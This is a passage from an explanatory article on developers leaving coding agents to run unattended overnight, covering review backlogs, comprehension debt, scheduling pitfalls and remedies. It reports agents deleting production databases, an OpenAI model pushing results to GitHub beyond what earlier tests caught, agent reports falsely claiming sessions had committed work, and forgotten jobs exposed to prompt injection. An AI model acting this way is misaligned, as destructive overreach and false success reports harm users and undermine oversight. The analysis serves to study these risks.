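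OpenAI chose which failures to describe and judged their severity itself. It gives no number of runs, so nobody can calculate how often the model overstepped. Still, its account is better evidence that run length itself matters than any of the individual cases. The Grigorev and PocketOS agents each went wrong with a few commands in an ordinary working session. OpenAI's model got its result onto GitHub because it kept going after earlier models had stopped, and the company's existing tests, designed for shorter work, had not caught this behaviour. A developer who tries a new model for 20 minutes may learn equally little about how it will behave overnight.

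### No denominator

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, has an entry for the PocketOS deletion that draws on three reports. Such a catalogue cannot show how often unattended runs lead to accidents, because nobody knows how many runs took place without one.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 developers each run an agent every night, which makes 3.65 million runs a year. If one run in 10,000 destroys something important, there are 365 serious accidents a year. If one in a million does, there are three or four. A handful of press reports would fit the lower rate if most accidents become public, or the higher rate if only about one in a hundred does. The two rates call for very different advice, and the published cases can't show which is closer to the truth.

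Some accidents are more likely to be reported than others. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, helped by a nine-second deletion and a profane apology from the agent. The options-software post drew more than 1,400 responses, and according to TechRadar most of them blamed the developer for lacking basic skills. A developer who reads that thread and later loses a folder overnight has good reason not to report it. People with an audience or a business to defend have more reason to publish, and Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane each had at least one.

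Some damage also goes unnoticed. Yuvanelis still does not know whether his nightly job deleted real commits along with their branches. Developers soon notice a deleted database because the application stops working, but they may not notice a copied password because the original is still there. This may be why the cases here all involve lost data, money or control, and none is a confirmed theft of credentials from an individual's overnight run. Small losses, such as a configuration file that an agent overwrote or $40 of tokens spent on an unwanted feature, are presumably the most common but too minor for most developers to post about.

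Some reports may also blame agents too readily. Grigorev calls his incident his own fault, and a hurried engineer could have run the same command without an agent. A fair comparison would need the rate at which people in this group delete their own databases, which nobody has measured either.

Publicity may affect whether deleted data is recovered. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer asked on the company's support forum for help with a volume that had disappeared on 13 April. The loss may not have involved an agent. In the thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee replied that a deletion requested through the API was immediate and permanent. But Railway later said that it keeps offsite disaster backups for every customer, even those who don't set up their own, so the data in that volume may have been recoverable too.

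## How supervision becomes approval after the fact

To supervise an agent, a person has to know what it is doing, be able to stop it, and have time to judge an action before it takes effect. A developer who starts an agent at 11 p.m. and merges its work at 8 a.m. is only nominally in charge of it overnight.

A developer who sleeps while an agent runs finds out what it did only in the morning, from its commits, its logs and its own report. These reports are least reliable when they claim success. Yuvanelis, for example, read that twelve sessions had committed work, though none of them had started.

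A sleeping developer can't stop the agent, so the only limits overnight are the ones set that evening, such as a cap on sessions, a prepaid balance or a credential withheld from the agent. These cover only the problems the developer foresaw. An alert can wake the developer, but a program has to detect the problem first. That is hard when the agent is building the wrong feature, because it makes the same regular commits and passes the same kind of tests as an agent building the right one.

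Whether a developer has time to judge an action depends on the action. A commit on a separate branch can wait for days, while a sent message or a deletion like the one at PocketOS takes effect at once. A developer whose overnight run ends in a pull request was unaware of the agent's actions as they happened and couldn't stop them, but can still reject the code. Approval after the fact can be a real check on the code, but it can't undo what the agent did during the run, such as sending a password to an outside server.

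### What the developer has given up

Osmani uses the four kinds of loop described in Anthropic's loop guide. From one kind to the next, the developer gives up first some of the checking, then the decision to stop, then the trigger, and finally the prompt. The guide recommends the fourth kind, proactive loops, for recurring, well-defined work such as bug reports and dependency upgrades.

The scripted loop fits this scale awkwardly. In Huntley's one-line version, the developer no longer starts each run and, because the prompt lets the agent pick the task, gives up most of the choice of what to do next. In a goal-based loop, a second model checks whether to stop, but the bare loop has no such check. It therefore sits close to the proactive end, without the exit that Anthropic's scheme assumes for each task.

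A scheduled job can belong to either of the two upper levels, depending on its prompt. A nightly job that always updates the same list of dependencies is time-based. Anthropic gives the example of a job that takes the top bug from an issue tracker at 2 a.m., attempts a fix and opens a draft pull request. Whoever files and ranks the bugs decides which one that job works on, and they may not be the job's owner.

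| Arrangement | Does the owner know what it is doing? | Can the owner stop it? | Is there time to judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched session with permission prompts | Yes | Yes, at once | Yes, before most risky actions |
| `/goal` while the owner works nearby | When they look | Within minutes | For code, yes |
| Ralph loop overnight, merging its own work | No | No | Only after the change is live |
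| Nightly job that opens one pull request | No | No | For code, yes |
| Schedule that the owner has forgotten | No | Only if they remember it | Nobody is judging |

Osmani asked an agent to study competing products and prepare changes that would fill the gaps in his own. He read the agent's research but did not read the code closely, and he almost pushed some of the changes before finding that they would have made the product much more complicated for little gain. Osmani says he had delegated the task but was "close to delegating the judgment as well", which is not on the scale. He was awake and had written the request himself, so the same thing can happen outside overnight runs. A developer facing a whole night's output has more reason to read the summary and skip the code.

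### More auto-approval, more interruptions

Anthropic's February study gives a more hopeful account of what happens when people stop approving each action. According to a Blockchain News summary, new Claude Code users fully auto-approve about 20% of their sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rise, from about 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop reviewing each action, let Claude work, and intervene when needed. On this view, they still supervise the agent by monitoring it.

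The argument has some force, because approving each action was often a weak safeguard. Anthropic reported in August that users approve 97% of permission prompts. A high rate is expected because most prompts concern harmless commands, but paid testers in Anthropic's experiment also let through most of the dangerous ones. Someone who watches the output and interrupts one turn in eleven may be supervising more closely than someone who routinely clicks "yes".

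The figures don't prove this, though. A user with permission prompts can refuse a bad command. Without prompts, the main way to object is to interrupt, so interruptions could rise even if people object less often overall. Anthropic itself points out that the default settings at the time required manual approval, so some of the increase in auto-approval may come from people adjusting the tool to their preferences.

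The experienced users are also an unusual group. The auto-approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, according to Anthropic's captions, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. People who use a coding agent that heavily may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

Monitoring requires somebody to be there. Suppose a Ralph loop runs 24 sessions in a night, each a single turn, and an experienced owner would have interrupted 9% of them. That makes about two interruptions a night, with only about a 10% chance (0.91^24) that no session would have needed one. The true interruption rate could well be higher, because the 9% is an average over turns that mostly last less than a minute, and a 20-minute turn gives the owner more to object to. Some of those interruptions would have been minor, but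 experienced users still regularly find a reason to step in, and they can't do that overnight.

Jellyfish Research found that more than 80% of long-running turns involved little supervision, and that such turns produced the most code in long tasks. This suggests that monitoring is weakest in long turns, where a mistake has the most time to grow. The developers were not necessarily asleep, since they may have been in a meeting or reading another agent's output.

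### The morning after 71 issues

At five minutes per issue, h0bb3 would need almost six hours to review the night's 71 issues. Five minutes is enough to read the request, look through the change and try the feature once, but it is quick for a feature the reviewer has never seen. At 15 minutes each, the review would take nearly 18 hours, about twice as long as the run itself.

Few people have six hours to review 71 features before starting their own work. In two hours, the developer could review each feature for about 100 seconds, or review 24 of them for five minutes each and leave 47 unread. If the agents produced 71 features every night and the developer kept reading 24 a day, 235 would be unread after five nights, and catching up would take almost 20 hours.

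Acting on the review is also harder after the agents have merged everything. If the developer dislikes the 12th feature, the 40th may already depend on it. Removing the 12th would then mean repairing the 40th, while leaving it in takes no work that morning. Keeping pull requests open avoids this problem, but if there are many, each one the developer accepts can conflict with the rest.

Holloran merged 33 of 36 pull requests from one run within a few hours. If he looked at all 36 in three hours, he averaged five minutes on each, though he doesn't report how he divided his time. His agents had already run the tests and passed each change to a second model, so he may have needed less time than h0bb3, but careful reading becomes difficult at about five minutes per pull request.

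### Rubber stamps

Lulla and colleagues found practitioners worrying in online discussions about rubber-stamping, which means approving changes without examining them. Some pointed out that nightly loops can open more pull requests than a team can review, which defeats the human check that was supposed to make the loop safe. Tired reviewers still approve changes and "the pipeline still reports green", so the record doesn't distinguish careful approvals from careless ones. Another commenter argued that loops last only where somebody is already paid to review their output. An individual's side project has no paid reviewer.

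*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, gives some support to this. It found that 79% of the merged pull requests people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. With AI, contributors who owned little of the code got their changes accepted faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, the reverse of the pattern without AI. A missing comment doesn't prove that nobody read the change, since a maintainer can read every line and merge without commenting.

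*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects, and measures the share of pull requests that got at least one formal review from a person other than the author. For operators of agent fleets, that share fell from roughly 50% in early 2024, when the study's methods detected no AI-written pull requests, to below 30%. Among repositories that stayed active throughout, it fell less, to a median of 40%. These are mostly organisations, so the figures serve only as a comparison for individual developers. An individual with no colleagues starts with no outside review.

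The same study found that human comments per thousand lines fell for every type of pull request, including those without detectable AI. That may mean that reviewers pay less attention, as the study suggests, but the measure also falls if people write the same number of comments on longer changes. In contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it examined drew more comments on average than human ones, even though agents' pull requests merged faster. So reviewers still pay attention in some projects. Differences in project type and counting method probably explain part of the disagreement.

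### Comprehension debt

Comprehension debt is the gap between the code that exists and the code its owner understands. Lulla and colleagues trace the term to Osmani and to Cobus Greyling, who maintains a public collection of loop designs, and note that the gap grows with the speed of the loop. They distinguish it from cognitive surrender, in which developers use loops to avoid thinking rather than to speed up work they already understand. The software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey uses "cognitive debt" for a team's version of the problem, in which colleagues lose their shared understanding of a system. A solo developer who doesn't understand part of the code has no colleague who might remember how it works.

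Ronacher explains in *The Coming Loop* that the code itself can make this worse, because models respond to a local failure with a local defence and a loop repeats that response. In the spending program, a developer who understood the code might fix the comma bug by storing every amount as a whole number of cents, so that no comma could reach the file. A series of sessions might instead add a special case to `list`, another to `total` and a fallback for files that contain both kinds of damage. Each addition would pass its tests, and after a month the program would look more robust but be much harder to follow.

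Ronacher wants to be able to explain his code to another person without first asking a machine to explain it to him. He also worries about people who can maintain their software only with the strongest models, if the price rises or they lose access. Individuals on a flat subscription are particularly exposed to price changes. Anthropic has already announced one that would have affected their loops, then suspended it.

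Comprehension debt and rubber-stamping reinforce each other. A developer who doesn't understand last week's code takes longer to review today's changes to it, or reviews them less thoroughly. Approving those changes without understanding them leaves even more unfamiliar code for the next review. The debt can go unnoticed for months because it causes no trouble until the developer has to fix a fault or change the design without the agent's help.

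### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence against these worries comes from a company rather than individual developers, so it is only a comparison. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, active developers were opening an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2. The paper attributes only part of this increase to AI, with a cautious estimate of 1.46 times for adopting and using the tools.

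Reversals and repairs did not become more common, which suggests that reviewers were not carelessly approving bad code. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after a developer merged an AI-written change, the next pull request was no more likely to be a bug fix than a new feature. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers call essentially flat.

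However, each reviewer's load roughly doubled, because the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| A human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

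Because there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, the 21% that received a written human comment still amounted to roughly 1.7 times as many as before. But the typical reviewer kept writing about three commented reviews a month while roughly doubling their approvals without a comment.

There are good reasons not to apply the reassuring half of these results to overnight runs. He and colleagues point out that reversals and quick fixes miss many defects and don't measure how easy the code will be to maintain. The growing number of pull requests also dilutes the share that are reversals, and the number of reversals per developer did go up. AI-written changes became the majority only late in the study, so there was little time for comprehension debt to show.

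The company also had a developer who started the agent's work and was usually around while it ran, and a colleague who could then review the result. In an individual's overnight run, nobody directs the agent as it works, and the only human review is the developer's reading of the code the next morning. The study is good evidence that lighter review need not cause a sudden collapse in quality at a firm with tests, automated reviewers and engineers who know the product. It is unclear whether the same holds for one person running an agent in a loop.

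### Ways to stay involved

In his January essay, Huntley advises people to watch the loop, because personal development and learning come from watching. He says that an engineer who notices a type of failure should fix its cause so that it never happens again. He suggests prompting each pass by hand, or adding a pause so that the loop waits for a keypress before it takes the next task. This restores all three requirements, because the developer knows what happened, can stop, and has as long as they like to judge. It also ends the unattended run, because the loop can't move past its first task until someone presses a key. Huntley doesn't always follow this advice, and in the same essay he describes running loops while he is away from the keyboard, working as a DJ. A reasonable compromise is to watch a new loop for several passes and leave it alone only when it has stopped producing surprises.

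Dex's answer is to limit the output to one small change a night, so that the time available for review determines how much the agents produce. A developer who has an hour each morning and needs 15 minutes to understand a change can review four, so the loop should stop after four even if the agents could produce more. This follows Osmani's advice, as Lulla and colleagues report it, to raise an agent's autonomy only as far as one can check the result with acceptable effort. Greyling similarly recommends starting with loops that only report what they find, and letting them act unattended once their verifier has proved reliable.

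Dex defended this position in a public debate with Huntley and others. According to *The Great Loops Debate* (Howe, Horthy and colleagues, 2026), he recommends aiming to work two to three times faster through small loops, while keeping code review and ownership of the design. That figure is a recommended target, not a measurement. He warned that a pull request nobody has read can look polished and still be wrong in ways that matter, and he had seen no convincing evidence that review bots solve this. He would like people to no longer have to read all the code, but he thinks models will have to improve first. Dex and at least one speaker on the other side sell tools to developers.

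Holloran's system leaves every merge to him and is designed to save his attention. He gets a review request only after a pull request has passed every automatic check. When an agent needs a decision that is his to make, it writes the question in a file under a fixed number instead of guessing. A comment on each pull request lists the checks, the number of review rounds, and the findings the agent chose to skip, with reasons. Holloran reads the skipped findings first.

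That is a sensible place to start because it shows him where one model flagged a problem and another dismissed it. It can't show him a fault that both models missed, or a feature that works but shouldn't exist. The merge restriction is the stronger part of the design because it holds even when he is tired, but it guarantees only that a person clicks the button, not how much they read first.

Ronacher remains unconvinced. When a harness decides whether the work is finished, the model reports "done" to another machine, and he feels reduced to a messenger. So far he uses loops only for temporary code and for translations he can verify mechanically. Developers who do the same avoid most of the comprehension debt, because they throw the code away or already understand the original, but they give up much of what attracts people to overnight runs.

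### The claim that nobody needs to read the code

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same problem. Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, agrees that people rubber-stamp agents' code because the change looks right, the tests pass, and careful review takes more effort than anyone will make. He argues that mandatory human review therefore slows everything down while providing only the appearance of assurance, and that an independent agent should review the code instead. People would step in for high-risk changes, new architectural choices, regulated code, or cases where the reviewing agent is uncertain.

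He supports his point about human reviewers with earlier research at Microsoft, which found that reviewers rarely catch deep logical errors and that review mainly helps by spreading knowledge and making code easier to maintain. A developer skimming 71 features is unlikely to do better. An agent can also read the whole project and run the tests on every change, at any hour.

The paper offers no new data, however, and its evidence about agents mostly concerns their ability to solve well-specified tasks and write plausible review comments. Monperrus addresses the objection that a reviewing agent may share the blind spots of the agent that wrote the code if both use the same model. He suggests using several different models and requiring them to agree. That would help with bugs, but much less with Osmani's near miss, where the code may have worked and the mistake was asking for it, because an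 agent that checks a change against the request has no basis for rejecting the request itself.

To give developers knowledge of the code, Monperrus proposes that agents write explanations on demand. This helps only developers who know what to ask, and someone who doesn't know that the program gained a second way of storing expenses won't ask about it. Monperrus is probably right that reading every line is a waste of time for the spending program or a prototype that its author will soon delete. His case is much weaker for software that other people rely on and one person has to repair, because keeping it running depends partly on that person's understanding.

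### Schedules that outlive their owner's attention

All these remedies depend on the owner remembering the loop. A scheduled job keeps running after the owner loses interest in the project, and it is easy to forget because the owner doesn't have to do anything to keep it going.

rickhigh, in *The Two Claude Code Schedulers That Run on Your Machine*, calls forgetting to stop a fixed-interval loop the most common pitfall, and describes the seven-day expiry of `/loop` as the safety net. The net has large holes, because a loop that fires every five minutes can run 2,016 times in seven days. Closing the session doesn't necessarily end it for good. According to Anthropic, resuming the conversation generally restores any task that has not expired, so a developer who reopens Monday's session on Thursday to check something may restart Monday's loop as well.

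Cron entries and cloud schedules lack even that limit. After three months, Anthropic's 2 a.m. bug-fixing job could have opened about 90 draft pull requests. If the owner stops looking at them, the same bug may stay at the top of the list, and the job may try to fix it night after night. Lulla and colleagues mention practitioners' reports of a loop for repairing failed builds that used roughly eight million tokens in 48 hours, and of instructions that no longer match the state of the project.

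A forgotten scheduled job is even less supervised than an ordinary overnight run, whose owner knows it exists and will look at it in the morning. The owner of the forgotten job has stopped looking, but the job still has whatever credentials it had on the first night. The project may also change around it. If a private repository becomes public, strangers can write the bug reports the agent reads, and a prompt that used to be harmless now exposes the agent to prompt injection.

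Organisations have some protection from this. Anthropic lets the owner of a Team or Enterprise account switch off scheduled tasks for every member, so somebody else can stop a job after its author has left. An individual on a Pro plan has nobody else to do this. Lulla and colleagues found 12 repositories in which every loop had been switched off, so people do sometimes clean up, but this doesn't show how many of the remaining loops still have an attentive owner.

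As a simple safeguard, the script could count the pull requests still open from earlier nights before starting an agent, and exit if there are more than, say, three. The loop would then stop within days of its owner losing interest, and the review backlog would not keep growing. An end date in the script is cruder but works for jobs that produce no pull requests.

### Who answers for the run

Individual developers who run agents overnight use their own accounts, so they are usually the first to face the consequences. Amazon sent the bill for the DN42 scan to the person whose account the agent had used, and Grigorev blamed himself for the deletion he had allowed. Other people can be harmed too, such as customers whose bookings disappear or maintainers who receive pull requests that the senders have not read.

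The record may not show who did what. If a Ralph loop commits code at 3 a.m. with the developer's usual Git settings, the history lists the developer as the author. Holloran's separate account makes the agents' work visible, but the account is still his. Howe and colleagues discussed the general problem that a Git signature identifies one signer, whereas an agent's change may involve a person who asked for it, several agents and a reviewer. The panel wanted a chain connecting the original human request to the code in production, arguing that an organisation remains responsible when a machine performs the action.

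Huntley questioned whether software engineers carry the personal liability that other engineers do, and the panel left the question open. Monperrus keeps human approval where the law requires a named person to be accountable, which assumes that the person's approval is meaningful. A developer who approves 71 features in two hours would be familiar with few of the features they are accountable for.

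Looping leaves developers responsible but gives them fewer occasions to exercise that responsibility, so Ronacher's statement that it "removes responsibility more and more" is imprecise. In a watched session, the developer makes dozens of small decisions about the agent's work. In an overnight run, the developer makes nearly all of them before bed, by choosing the permissions, credentials, tests and stopping rule, and whoever sets these up still answers for what happens during the run. If something goes wrong, it is therefore more useful to ask what the agent had permission to do, and who gave it that permission, than whether somebody approved the result the next morning.
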